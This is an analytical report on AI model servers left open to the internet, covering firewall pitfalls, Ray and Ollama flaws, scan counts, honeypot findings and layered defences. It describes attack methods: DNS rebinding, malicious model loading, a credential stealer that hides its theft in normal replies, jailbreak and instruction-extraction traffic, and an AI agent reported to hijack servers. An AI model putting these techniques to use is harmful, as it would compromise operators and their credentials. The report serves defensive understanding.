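A firewall on the same machine may not protect a server that runs in Docker. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, warns that Docker routes traffic for published ports around ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. An operator can add a ufw rule that blocks port 11434, see it listed as active, and still have an open port. A firewall outside the machine, such as a cloud provider's, can still block the traffic.

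Putting 127.0.0.1 in front of the port number in the mapping fixes this. According to Cornelißen, other machines on the same local network segment could still reach the port before Docker 28.0.0, so operators need to update Docker too. The *Docker Compose* guide publishes the port only on loopback and has readers change a setting when they "intentionally expose it". Ollama could easily do the same in its own command. People who wanted remote access would have to make one small change, and everyone else would have a private server.

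### Web pages that reach a local server

A server that listens only on loopback can still receive requests from strangers through a web browser, because the browser runs on the same machine and the server's binding address doesn't block it. Browsers normally restrict how a page interacts with another site's server, but this protection has gaps.

CVE-2025-62593 in Ray allowed an attacker to run commands on a developer's laptop. The developer only had to be running Ray and visit a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement. The attack used DNS rebinding to make the browser treat the local Ray server as part of the attacker's site.

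Ray tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any whose User-Agent header, which identifies the program making the request, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers normally do. But scripts in Firefox and Safari can change this header. Chrome didn't let scripts change it, so the attack didn't work there. A comment in Ray's source code, which OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces, already called the check "very weak".

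According to OSV, which scores the flaw 9.4, an attacker can use the browser to reach Ray servers on other machines in a private corporate network. This weakens the trusted-network argument, because an operator can keep every Ray port off the internet and still let attackers in through the browser of any employee who reads web pages at work.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw by properly checking where browser requests come from. Saglam also advises developers to bind Ray to loopback, which is good general advice but wouldn't have stopped this attack. Requiring a token would have stopped it, because the malicious page can't read or guess the token.

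On 17 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that US federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. The fix had been available for almost nine months, so people who still ran an older version share the blame for attacks in that period. But until November 2025 a developer could have followed all of Ray's network advice and still been vulnerable.

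By default, Ollama's API accepts requests from web pages only if they are hosted on the same machine, but operators can allow other origins. The FAQ gives an example setting that allows every browser extension in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and mentions that operators can name specific extensions instead. An operator who copies the broad setting gives every installed extension access to an API that can delete models.

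### What Ray does now

Ray's developers have been changing the default in stages. The table is based on Ray's token guide, except for the last row, which comes from the version of that guide for Ray's next releases.

| Version | What happens if the operator changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | Ray has no authentication |
| From 2.52 | Authentication is available but off |
| From 2.59 | A cluster that a Python script starts on its own machine creates and uses a token. The command for starting a cluster by hand uses a token if it finds one, and otherwise starts without authentication and logs a warning |
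| From 2.61 | Every cluster requires a token. The command refuses to start a cluster without one |

Ray 2.52 left authentication off by default, and operators had to set RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token" to turn it on. Saglam's 2025 announcement said that authentication would ship as "an opt-out", which an operator could have read to mean that 2.52 turned it on.

The design for Ray 2.61 handles mistakes well. If one machine has no token, or has authentication turned off while the rest of the cluster uses it, the cluster rejects that machine and never falls back to running without authentication. SGLang's tokenizer loader, by contrast, retried a failed load with less protection. Operators can still turn off Ray's authentication, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

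Ray's developers still require a private network even when tokens are used. Everyone shares the same token, which doesn't expire. Ray sends it in plaintext unless the operator adds encryption, so someone who can monitor the network traffic could copy it. Tokens do stop a stranger who has only found the port, which was all the ShadowRay attackers needed to do.

### Does a deployment error rule out a vulnerability?

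When Ray 2.52.0 shipped with authentication off by default, the security company VulnCheck treated the default itself as a flaw. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and classifies it as CWE-1188, the category for insecure defaults. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-34351 on 27 November 2025.

The identifier CVE-2025-34351 lasted less than a week. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that VulnCheck withdrew it by 2 December, at MITRE's request after a dispute, because it wasn't a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". A week later, VulnCheck added a second reason, that the record conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

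The second reason is better because two identifiers for nearly the same problem would confuse people. The first relies heavily on the developer's own statement of what the software is for. Some deference to that statement is necessary, because otherwise every program that runs code on request would count as vulnerable. But under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation may exclude an insecure default only if it is well documented and widely known. Anyscale had documented Ray's insecure default by 2025, but it is less certain that the default was widely known, since some experts had never heard of the Jobs API.

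Another problem with the trusted-network argument is that a deployment error and an unsafe default can both contribute to the same break-in. An operator who exposes a server to an untrusted network has made a mistake, but a developer who ships that server without authentication enabled can't put all the blame on the operator.

CISA's order about CVE-2025-62593 was easy to follow because agencies could install a fixed version. CVE-2023-48022 had no fixed version in 2023 or 2024, so operators had to work out for themselves whether their network was safe, which is much harder than comparing version numbers.

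### Dividing the responsibility

How much blame an operator deserves depends on the software's default settings and on whether the operator's changes had the effect they expected. Operators who change nothing are exposed if the default is insecure, while a secure default protects them until they follow an unsafe example. Operators who try to protect themselves can still be exposed if the setting they rely on doesn't work.

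| Case | Type of problem | Who bears more of the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ray's Jobs API, exposed to the internet | Insecure default | Shared until 2.52, then increasingly the operator |
| Ray on a laptop, attacked through a browser | Coding flaw behind an insecure default | The developers before the fix, the operator afterwards |
| TorchServe's allowed_urls | Insecure default | The developers |
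| Ollama, normal installation set to 0.0.0.0 | Secure default, unsafe example | Mostly the operator |
| Ollama, official container command | Secure default reversed by the image and the command | Mostly the developers |
| vLLM's --kv-ip | Setting that didn't limit the listener | The developers |

The case for blaming the operator is strongest with Ollama's normal installation, because the program is private until somebody deliberately opens it. Ollama's developers could still reduce accidental exposure by using a private address in their examples and stating next to them that the server has no login.

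An operator who runs the container command makes no comparable choice. They run a command from the developers' own announcement, on a type of machine the developers can expect people to use, and can't see the danger unless they know Docker's port rules. Docker's developers share some responsibility because Docker makes a mapped port public unless the user restricts it.

Ray before 2.52 is the hardest case. Operators who put a dashboard on the internet ignored or missed advice that had been in the documentation since at least late 2023. But Ray had no authentication they could turn on, so they had to restrict access with a proxy or a private network. Anyscale knew from March 2024 that attackers were exploiting this on a large scale, and took another twenty months to add authentication. The trusted-network argument was a fair defence of the original design, but it became weaker as the attacks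 continued.

PyTorch's developers have a better claim to the same defence, because the programmers who build on its distributed features can choose where to listen and how to restrict access. vLLM's developers did this for --kv-ip after researchers reported the problem. The people who run the finished server often don't know that PyTorch has opened a port, so the duty to close it falls mainly on the developers who build on PyTorch.

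## What internet scans and decoy servers have found

Researchers can scan the internet to estimate roughly how many model servers strangers can reach, but scans reveal little about what happens to those servers. Researchers can also put decoy servers (honeypots) online and record what visitors try, although this can't show how much harm real owners suffer.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000, mostly because researchers counted them differently.

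### How scanners recognise a model server

Most server programs can be identified by anyone who connects to them. Ollama's start page shows its name, and many chat interfaces put theirs in the page title. Search engines for internet-connected devices, such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA, contact addresses across the internet and store the replies. A researcher can search the stored replies for these identifying details without contacting any server. Cisco used Shodan this way to look for Ollama servers, partly to avoid probing machines that might be badly secured.

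A stored reply may be out of date, and it doesn't show whether the server would run a model for a stranger. The researcher has to send a request to find that out. Asking for the list of installed models is harmless, but the only proper way to test whether a stranger could delete a model is to delete one.

### What the 320,102 services were

Hou and colleagues used both internet scans and decoy servers. They first searched FOFA for the fingerprints of 15 programs and had found 320,102 services by 20 April 2025. Only about half of these were model servers.

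| Type of software | Programs | Services | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Ollama | 155,423 | 49% |
| Other model servers | vLLM, llama.cpp, GPT4All, Llamafile, Ray Serve | 13,287 | 4% |
| Chat, image and demo interfaces | Open WebUI, Jan, NextChat, ComfyUI, Gradio, AnythingLLM, Text Generation Web UI | 122,335 | 38% |
| General programming tools | Jupyter Notebook, FastAPI | 29,057 | 9% |

Many of those 29,057 services may be unrelated to language models, because Jupyter is a notebook for any kind of Python work and FastAPI is a library for building any kind of web interface.

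The number of services can also exceed the number of machines. One domain name accounts for 6,206 of the services, all on two IP addresses. The researchers suggest that someone deployed the same ready-made software image thousands of times. The services could also come from a decoy or from a web server set up to answer for any name.

The researchers then sent requests without credentials to a random sample of each program's services, leaving out FastAPI and AnythingLLM because they have no standard API. Of 384 Ollama services, 309 answered, or 80.5%. At that rate, about 125,000 of all 155,423 Ollama services would answer, plus or minus 6,000. That margin covers only sampling error, and the true number of open Ollama servers could be much lower if some of the services were decoys or duplicates.

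Only 10 of the 362 vLLM services sampled answered, which suggests that about 170 of all 6,077 would, with a plausible range of 90 to 300. Hou and colleagues generally read low rates as a sign of more defensive configurations, and some of these operators had no doubt set an API key. But much other web software also uses vLLM's usual port, 8000, so some of the 6,077 may not have been vLLM servers. The sample doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. Either way, 6,077 is a poor estimate of how many vLLM servers a stranger could use.

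The same calculation for all 13 sampled programs gives about 133,000 services that answered, 94% of them Ollama. The study is therefore mostly evidence about Ollama, although its title refers to LLM deployment in general.

### Odd results for individual functions

Hou and colleagues also report how often each of Ollama's functions responded.

| Ollama function | Responses from 384 services |
|---|---|
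| List the installed models | 289 |
| Download (pull) a model | 256 |
| Generate text | 220 |
| Delete a model | 109 |
| Create a model | 33 |
| Report the software version | 9 |

These figures are hard to believe, because Ollama has no authentication on any of these functions. A server that lists its models for a stranger should normally report its version too. The researchers suggest that operators had hardened their servers. An operator can block individual paths with a proxy, but it would be strange to hide the version number while still letting strangers download models.

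More likely, the researchers sent some requests in a form that Ollama doesn't accept. Some of the services may also have been imitations that copied only the popular functions. The paper also gives two rates for the model list, 75.26% in a table and 70.57% in the text.

Hou and colleagues also say they sent only read-only requests, so the 109 responses counted for deletion don't show that those servers would have deleted a model, or that the other 275 would have refused. On an ordinary Ollama server without a proxy, anyone who can list the models can also delete them. The overall figure of 309 seems usable, but the rates for individual functions don't.

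### Ten months of watching Ollama

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study with Censys, tracked Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. News reports usually quote this total, often as though all the hosts were online at the same time.

About 36% of the hosts, or 63,000, appeared in only one observation. Another 13%, about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all observations.

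The 7.23 million observations over 293 days come to about 24,700 per day. SentinelLABS doesn't state how often it checked each host, but it observed the persistent hosts about 240 times each on average, which fits one check a day with some gaps. If so, only about 25,000 Ollama servers were reachable on a typical day, a seventh of the headline number.

A host seen once may be a laptop that someone briefly opened to the internet, a test server that ran for an afternoon, or a machine that the researchers had already counted. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so if SentinelLABS identified hosts by address, it could have counted one PC many times. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. By another, only 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies.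 SentinelLABS considers both classifications accurate but couldn't classify 16% to 19% of hosts.

SentinelLABS reports that 48% of hosts had "tool-calling capabilities", which it takes to mean that they can run code and use other systems. This seems to be a misreading. In Ollama, that label describes a model that can write a request to use a tool, and any tool is run by the application that called the model. A stranger who calls the model directly gets the written request back, but the server doesn't run the tool. The 48% therefore shows how common these models are, not how many servers are connected to anything worth attacking, though some surely are.

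SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions that tell the model to drop its safety restrictions. The owners may have written these instructions, or strangers may have added them through the open API.

### Why the totals differ

In September 2025 Cisco found more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) gives Cisco's exact figure as 1,139 and also reports an unnamed researcher's count from April 2026. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026.

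| Who counted | When | Result | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 | Services with Ollama's fingerprint in FOFA |
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | About 125,000 | Estimate of the services that would answer |
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Servers found through Shodan |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
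| Researcher cited by AI Productivity | April 2026 | About 25,000 | Publicly accessible servers |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers in a one-day scan |

Cisco probably found only a small part of what was online. Five months before its count, Hou and colleagues had already estimated more than a hundred times as many servers. AI Productivity therefore can't be right that exposure grew 22-fold in seven months, a figure it got by comparing the April figure with Cisco's.

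SentinelLABS's count of 175,108 differs from the later counts mostly because it is a running total and they are snapshots. It includes hosts that were online for only one day in May 2025, which a scan the following year would not find.

Hou and colleagues' estimate of 125,000 services for April 2025 is five times the daily average from SentinelLABS for much the same period. Outdated records in FOFA can't explain the gap, since the estimate includes only services that would answer. Part of the gap may come from counting services instead of machines, as with the 6,206 services on two addresses. Decoys probably contribute too, because a good decoy returns a convincing list of models and a scanner can't easily tell it from a real server. Lumelsky and Elbaz's count of Ray servers had the same problem. No one seems to have measured how many of the Ollama servers in these counts are decoys.

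The best estimate for 2025 and early 2026 seems to be about 25,000 servers at a time, because the daily average from SentinelLABS and the April count agree. The figure is still rough, because the daily average depends on a guess about how often SentinelLABS checked, and the April count comes from a site that doesn't name the researcher.

It is even harder to tell whether exposure is growing. Rapid7's count of 7,675 might be low because many owners closed their servers after Bleeding Llama became public in May 2026, or only because Rapid7 applied a stricter test. The most useful evidence on growth comes from Censys, which repeated its own scan. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that exposures rose by that much over nine months. But the figure covers AI tools in general, so exposed Ollama servers could have become rarer over the same period.

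Some wider counts need even more care. Intruder, a security company, advertised a scan of "1 million exposed AI targets". It searched public certificate records for web addresses beginning with words like "ai" or "llm", and found just over two million hosts with one million exposed services. This method would count a company's marketing page if its address started with "ai". Hammouchi and Lenzini cite what is probably the same scan as covering about a million exposed AI endpoints, although the selection method doesn't show that all the services were AI endpoints.

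Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them with an HTTP authentication gate. The 2% covers only the servers that the scan recognised, so it can't be taken as the share of all AI servers on the internet that require authentication. A server that demands a password before it reveals anything is harder to recognise as an AI server, so a scan will tend to miss it.

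None of these scans can establish whether an owner opened the server on purpose, and none of them can see servers on private networks.

### Traces of strangers on real servers

Rapid7 also read the model lists of the 7,675 Ollama servers. Any model that a stranger downloads to a server or creates there appears in that server's list. Rapid7 found likely traces of strangers on 4,209 servers (54.8%), and Cornelißen lists those traces.

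| Trace in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names, some of which include the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 |
| Models loaded from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| Models named gpt-4o, gpt-4 and claude-3-opus, all on one server | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as the system's password file | 55 |

The rows add up to 7,874, so an affected server had nearly two kinds of trace on average.

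In total, 1,817 servers (24%) had models loaded from a bare IP address. This is strong evidence that someone other than the owner loaded them, because public model registries have domain names and few owners would use a numeric address, although someone with a private registry might. These are cases of remote model loading on real servers. Each completed download also showed whoever gave the command that the server could reach the internet.

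The marker names evidently came from a script that someone used to label servers that accepted commands. That person could have been a criminal or a careless researcher. Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, which suggests that nobody had looked at those model lists for five months.

The names of commercial models are the weakest evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer these models for download, so the entries are presumably smaller models that were given those names. An owner could have a good reason for doing this, since Ollama's documentation suggests such names for applications that expect them. The same three names appear on 1,190 servers, which suggests a shared script, but the script might come from a stranger, a popular installation guide or decoy software designed to look attractive.

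The file paths on the 55 servers show which files somebody sought, including environment variables, Amazon cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The method resembles Probllama, which Ollama fixed in 2024. Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers ran, so it can't tell from the traces whether anyone obtained the files.

The 54.8% could therefore be too high, because some traces may be the owners' own work or come from decoys. It could also be too low, because an intruder who deletes a model afterwards, or only sends prompts, leaves nothing in the list. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* describes the traces as artefacts in model names that Rapid7 interprets as evidence.

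Even so, this is better evidence of harm than any count of open ports, because more than half of the exposed servers showed some sign that a stranger had sent them a command.

Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers, about 6,000 machines, listed at least one of Ollama's cloud models. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it couldn't tell how many owners were signed in and had therefore exposed their cloud accounts too.

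### What one decoy server recorded

Hammouchi and Lenzini ran their decoy system, InferD, on one server from May to July 2026. It imitated 14 services, including Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. Although it was not advertised, it received its first probes within hours, and in eight weeks it recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses.

About 71% of the addresses sent only one request, so the remaining 680 or so sent about 93% of the traffic. Nearly two thirds of all requests asked only for the start page or the list of models. Many of the addresses belonged to well-known scanning services of the kind whose data researchers use to count exposed servers, so a large number of visits doesn't necessarily mean a large number of attackers.

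The most serious traffic came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM. Each one carried the credential stealer that could request IMDSv2 tokens. LiteLLM has a function for testing its connection to an outside tool, and a caller can misuse it to start a program on the server.

The program first searched the settings of every running process for about 80 names under which operators commonly store keys, including keys for OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. It then looked through configuration files and tried to use the machine's cloud identity to open password stores. A second version appeared three days after the first and added support for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes.

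It would have returned the stolen keys in the normal reply to the caller's request. A defender who watched only for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed the theft, because the server never opens one to deliver the keys.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes attacks on exposed AI systems that also involved LiteLLM gateways, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining. These attacks make it less likely that InferD recorded only an isolated experiment.

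InferD also handed out fake credentials, but nobody used them, and no AI agent carried out a longer series of actions on it. Hammouchi and Lenzini rightly don't take this as good news. They hadn't placed the credentials where thieves look for them, and InferD never runs a model, so a visitor who asks a question with a checkable answer can tell that something is wrong and leave. The cleverest attackers may therefore be missing from the data.

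### What fourteen decoys recorded

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a larger experiment that started in late October 2026. It used 14 decoys, run for the fraud-detection company Vectoral, that imitated open Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

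| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of models, version and health checks | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Searches for passwords and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks and proxy attempts aimed at other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Use of the model, including tests | 5.8% | 630 |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract instructions | 1.8% | 32 |
| Searches for servers that give AI agents access to tools | 1.4% | 2,161 |
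| Changes to models or administrative settings | 0.7% | 342 |

Only about 6% of the addresses requested output from a model, and many of those requests were tests. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times, which would be about a quarter of all requests in the "use of the model" row. Others sent a riddle about a farmer's sheep and changed the numbers each time, so that a decoy with a stored answer would get it wrong. Some asked which model was really running behind the advertised name. Such tests would help someone who plans to use or sell the server's computing time confirm that it really runs the advertised model.

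The 342 addresses in the last row matter more than their share of the traffic suggests. About 40 requests tried to create a model from a system file, as also happened on the 55 servers in Rapid7's scan. Other visitors told the server to contact callback services, and three senders tried to use the download function to scan the internal network. Two independent studies, one of decoys and one of exposed servers, found the same behaviour, so it is fairly safe to say that strangers do more than look at model lists.

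Some visitors tried to replace the model the decoy server was offering. On a real server, a successful replacement could let them control the answers users received. Lenhard points out that the attack could also reach users' own machines, because a coding assistant that trusts the server might run a command written by the attacker's model.

Vectoral's decoys received about 1,090 requests each per day, compared with about 430 for InferD's. The two projects imitated different services at different addresses, and a few persistent clients can change such averages considerably, so these figures don't establish that attacks more than doubled between the summer and the autumn.

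### GreyNoise and the 91,403 sessions

The most widely quoted figure from decoy servers comes from GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attack traffic. It counted 91,403 "attack sessions" against AI systems between October 2025 and January 2026. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes two campaigns behind these sessions.

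In one case, somebody sent registry addresses to servers such as Ollama to make them connect to a machine the sender controlled. This callback test, which Vectoral also saw, combines remote model loading with server-side request forgery. In the other case, somebody sent simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI endpoints to find out which models were available.

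According to HackingPassion, one campaign recorded by GreyNoise made about 80,000 requests in 11 days. If GreyNoise counted these as sessions, they account for almost nine tenths of its four-month total. The total would then reflect one very busy scanner more than the general level of danger.

"Attack" is also a strong word for sending a question about the United States. According to ThaiCERT's own summary, analysts considered the activity mainly reconnaissance, meaning preparation for later attacks. That may be right, but as with Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy, the records can't show what happened on real servers.

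### Who uses the stolen computing time

Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run paid AI models at the victim's expense. It calculated a worst-case cost of $46,000 per day, which applies to expensive commercial models on a large cloud account. Writers now use the same term for exposed servers, so readers can easily apply that figure to them by mistake. The owner of an Ollama server on a home PC pays for extra electricity and has a slower machine. The potential cost for an Ollama server that is signed in to the cloud is somewhere in between.

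Pillar Security, a company that specialises in AI, described a network it calls Operation Bizarre Bazaar. According to the news section of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the group looks for AI servers without a password and resells their computing time to people who want cheap output, such as thousands of phishing emails. Briefly's *Crooks are hijacking and reselling AI infrastructure* appears to cover the same research and mentions 35,000 attack sessions on decoys within a few weeks.

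HackingPassion puts the resale price at 40% to 60% below normal. That is plausible because the seller pays nothing for the hardware, but the same article wrongly states that Ollama listens on all interfaces by default, so its details may be unreliable. It is unclear how much of the market depends on open servers. Lenhard earlier investigated the resale of American models at steep discounts and found stolen keys and accounts that sellers had registered in bulk. Buyers who want a leading commercial model have little use for a small model running on a home computer.

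Open servers also attract criminals because they can be used for work that a commercial provider might block. Commercial providers look for abuse and close accounts, but the owner of an exposed Ollama server usually does not monitor how it is used, as SentinelLABS points out.

In June 2026 Sysdig found that an attacker had connected a hacking tool to an open Ollama server and used its model to make the tool's decisions. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* dates the discovery to 12 June and explains that the tool could identify the software on a target, match it to known vulnerabilities, write an exploit and attempt a break-in. The server's owner supplied the computing power for attacks on other people, and an investigator who traced the model's part in those attacks would have ended up at the owner's machine.

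The attacker seemed to be still testing the tool, according to VPNCentral. The case shows that the method is practical enough for someone to build, but not that it has led to successful break-ins. The method also has a weakness. The tool had to send its instructions as prompts to a model on a stranger's server, which allowed Sysdig to reconstruct each stage of its logic.

By October, an AI agent was taking over exposed models by itself and using them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026). The people behind ShadowRay had also used open Ray clusters for mining, but a Ray cluster runs any program it receives. Ollama's inference functions return only text, so an attacker needs another flaw or a second exposed service to mine on the same machine.

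SentinelLABS warns that attackers could hide behind exposed Ollama servers on home connections, because websites tend to trust traffic from home addresses. HackingPassion and MEXC present this as something that already happens, but SentinelLABS's data show only that the servers are available to use, and include no case of anyone hiding behind one. A phishing email written by a hijacked model still leaves from wherever the criminal sends it. To send traffic from the owner's address, the attacker needs a way to make the server connect elsewhere, such as the pull function, which offers little control, or a flaw that lets them run code.

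## Which protections stop which flaws

vLLM's security guide calls a carefully configured firewall "the best way" to protect a server, and later calls a reverse proxy "the most effective approach" to the gaps in the API key's protection. The two recommendations are compatible because a firewall controls which ports strangers can reach, while a proxy controls what they can request through a port that has to stay open, though some attacks get past both.

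### Two machines behind a firewall

Suppose a company runs a model that accepts images and is too big for one machine. Machine A runs the public API on port 8000 and half of the model, and machine B runs the other half. They exchange pickled messages over ZeroMQ, and A's internal port for these messages listens on all interfaces. A firewall allows all outgoing connections but blocks incoming connections from the internet except those to port 8000. Each weakness in this setup has appeared in a real model server.

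| Attack | Does the firewall stop it? |
|---|---|
| A chat request contains an image link to an internal address | No. The request arrives on the open port, and A makes the internal connection itself |
| A stranger calls /pause on port 8000 | No. An ordinary firewall checks the port, not the path |
| An engineer loads a model repository that contains malicious code | No. A downloads it over an outgoing connection |
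| A stranger sends a malicious pickle to A's internal port | Yes, if the stranger is outside the company's network |

Even the last answer depends on the others, because if a hostile model runs code on A, that code can send B a malicious pickle without crossing the firewall.

### A proxy that forwards only listed paths

An operator can put a reverse proxy in front of the model server, list the paths that users need, such as /v1/chat/completions, and have the proxy reject everything else. In the example, this blocks the call to /pause. It also blocks control functions that vLLM's developers add later, because their paths aren't on the list.

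The proxy works only if callers can't bypass it. If staff can still connect directly to A's port 8000, they can call /pause as before. The model server should therefore accept connections only from the proxy. Roboflow, a computer-vision company, gives users of its own inference server the same advice. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* recommends a proxy because OpenVINO's model server has no access control or encryption of its own.

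The forged image link gets through because it is inside a permitted request. For operators who can't update LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests a proxy that removes or rewrites image links. This takes more work because the proxy has to read the body of every request, and ordinary image links will stop working.

A strict list of allowed paths can also break health checks. If a load balancer requests /health through the proxy and that path isn't listed, the balancer will mark the server as down and stop sending it work. The operator can allow the path only for requests from the balancer's address. Roboflow's key check leaves health and metrics pages open so that monitoring keeps working, and the company advises restricting network access to them if their contents are sensitive.

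In the one documented case of a proxy stopping a real flaw, nginx protected the vLLM servers behind it from the Host header bypass. But nobody seems to have compared break-in rates for servers with and without a list of permitted paths, so the general argument for allowlisting is based on how the software works.

### A separate network for internal traffic

The example's firewall leaves A's internal port open to every device in the company. Network isolation fixes this by giving A and B a network that no other machine can use. The isolation can come from a physical network, a virtual one or rules in the system that runs the containers. Red Hat says its products restrict vLLM to an isolated network by default. It points customers who change that setup to OpenShift's NetworkPolicy rules, which control communication between containers, or to dedicated networks in podman, a program for running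 containers.

Isolation also prevents an attack that needs no open port. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* mentions ARP cache poisoning, in which a machine on the local network falsely claims another machine's IP address. B would then connect to the attacker's machine instead of A and unpickle whatever it received. If only A and B are on the network, no third machine can make the false claim. But B still unpickles whatever A sends, so an attacker who controls A can take over B.

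Homes and some offices rely on the router to keep strangers out. Under IPv4, the older internet addressing system, devices usually share one public address, and an outside connection reaches a device only if the router forwards it. Under IPv6, a device can have its own public address, so someone has to block incoming connections deliberately. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 281.9 million devices at the edges of IPv6 networks in 73 countries and regions, about 2.5% of which exposed at least one of the services studied. Most of these services are unrelated to AI, but the finding shows that an operator who writes firewall rules only for IPv4 may leave a server reachable over IPv6.

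The evidence that network isolation prevents break-ins is indirect. The ShadowRay attackers got in through dashboards exposed to the internet, so a private network would have kept them out. CERT/CC recommends network segmentation for SGLang's pickle sockets for the same reason, but gives no measurements.

### Limits on outgoing connections

Two of the attacks in the example require A to open a connection. An operator can restrict these connections on the machine, in the cloud provider's network or both.

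Hammouchi and Lenzini strictly limited outgoing connections from their decoys. All the decoy services run under one unprivileged user account, and the Linux kernel drops every new outgoing connection from that account, over IPv4 and IPv6, except to the machine itself. Replies to visitors still get out because they belong to connections that the visitors opened. The rule works even if the decoy software has bugs, but it requires the decoys' container to share the host's network. Docker usually gives a container its own network, and traffic from that network goes through a different set of firewall rules, so an operator who copied this rule might get no protection.

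Such a rule would have blocked two of the six image links in Sysdig's LMDeploy session, the ones to the metadata service and the callback site. The other four pointed to loopback, which the rule allows. Blocking those requires a URL check in the model server, or passwords on the services behind the ports. A limit set only in the cloud network can also fail to block requests to the metadata service, because Amazon's security groups don't filter traffic to it.

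Limits on outgoing connections would also have blocked the last step of Bleeding Llama, the upload to the attacker's registry.

The main drawback of restricting outbound connections is that model servers have legitimate reasons to make them. Sysdig's rule allows connections only to model storage and logging, so an engineer who wants a new model has to download it on another machine, check it and copy it to the storage, which is slower than typing a repository's name. In the example, this delay is useful because it gives someone a chance to notice the malicious code. If the operator instead allows connections to Hugging Face, the server can still download the malicious repository.

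Sysdig also recommends monitoring, and says an inference process should normally make no connections to private or loopback addresses. This is true of a server on one machine if its processes don't use network sockets to communicate with each other. In the example, B has to connect to A's private address all day, so the operator has to exempt that connection from the alarm. An attacker would use that same connection to get from A to B.

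Blocking outgoing connections doesn't stop data from leaving in a server's reply, which is how the credential stealer sent to InferD was meant to return what it found. The decoys never ran the stealer, so the deployment didn't test the kernel rule against a working attack.

### Encrypted sockets and what they cost

With CURVE, one side of a ZeroMQ connection is the server and holds a secret key. The other side, the client, needs the matching public key in advance and connects only to a machine that holds the secret key, so it will reject an impostor who redirects its traffic. According to ZeroMQ's *zmq_curve*, these roles don't depend on which side opens the port.

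CURVE in its simplest form protects A less well. PyZMQ's *Enabling CURVE security* warns that anyone who has the server's public key can connect, because clients can generate their own key pairs. The public key must therefore stay secret, like a shared password, unless the program also checks each client's key against a list.

Adding CURVE to existing software can leave some connections unencrypted. Jupyter introduced it for the connections between notebooks and kernels, the processes that run a notebook's code, but it is off by default, according to Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels*. The "auto" setting encrypts connections only to kernels that declare support and starts the rest without encryption, so an operator who chooses it may wrongly believe that every connection is encrypted. The "required" setting prevents kernels that don't declare support from starting.

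In mutual TLS, both sides must present a certificate. Ray's *TLS Authentication* describes a setup in which every container generates its own certificate, which lists the container's names and addresses. Ray's health check fails if it uses an unlisted address, even when the cluster is working normally. The documentation also warns of a large slowdown for small workloads but gives no figures.

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, measured how much mutual TLS slows web requests between programs in a Kubernetes cluster. The 99th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose by up to 3%. The test server waited 200 milliseconds before each reply to imitate real work, so 3% is about 7 milliseconds, which a person waiting for a chatbot wouldn't notice. Processor and memory use rose by up to 100%, but without mutual TLS the client used less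 than a tenth of a processor core at 3,200 requests per second.

The same researchers tested four service meshes, which add mutual TLS without changes to the application. The meshes raised response times by 8% to 166%. Istio was the slowest, partly because it also parsed every web request by default. The choice of mesh therefore affected response times much more than the encryption did.

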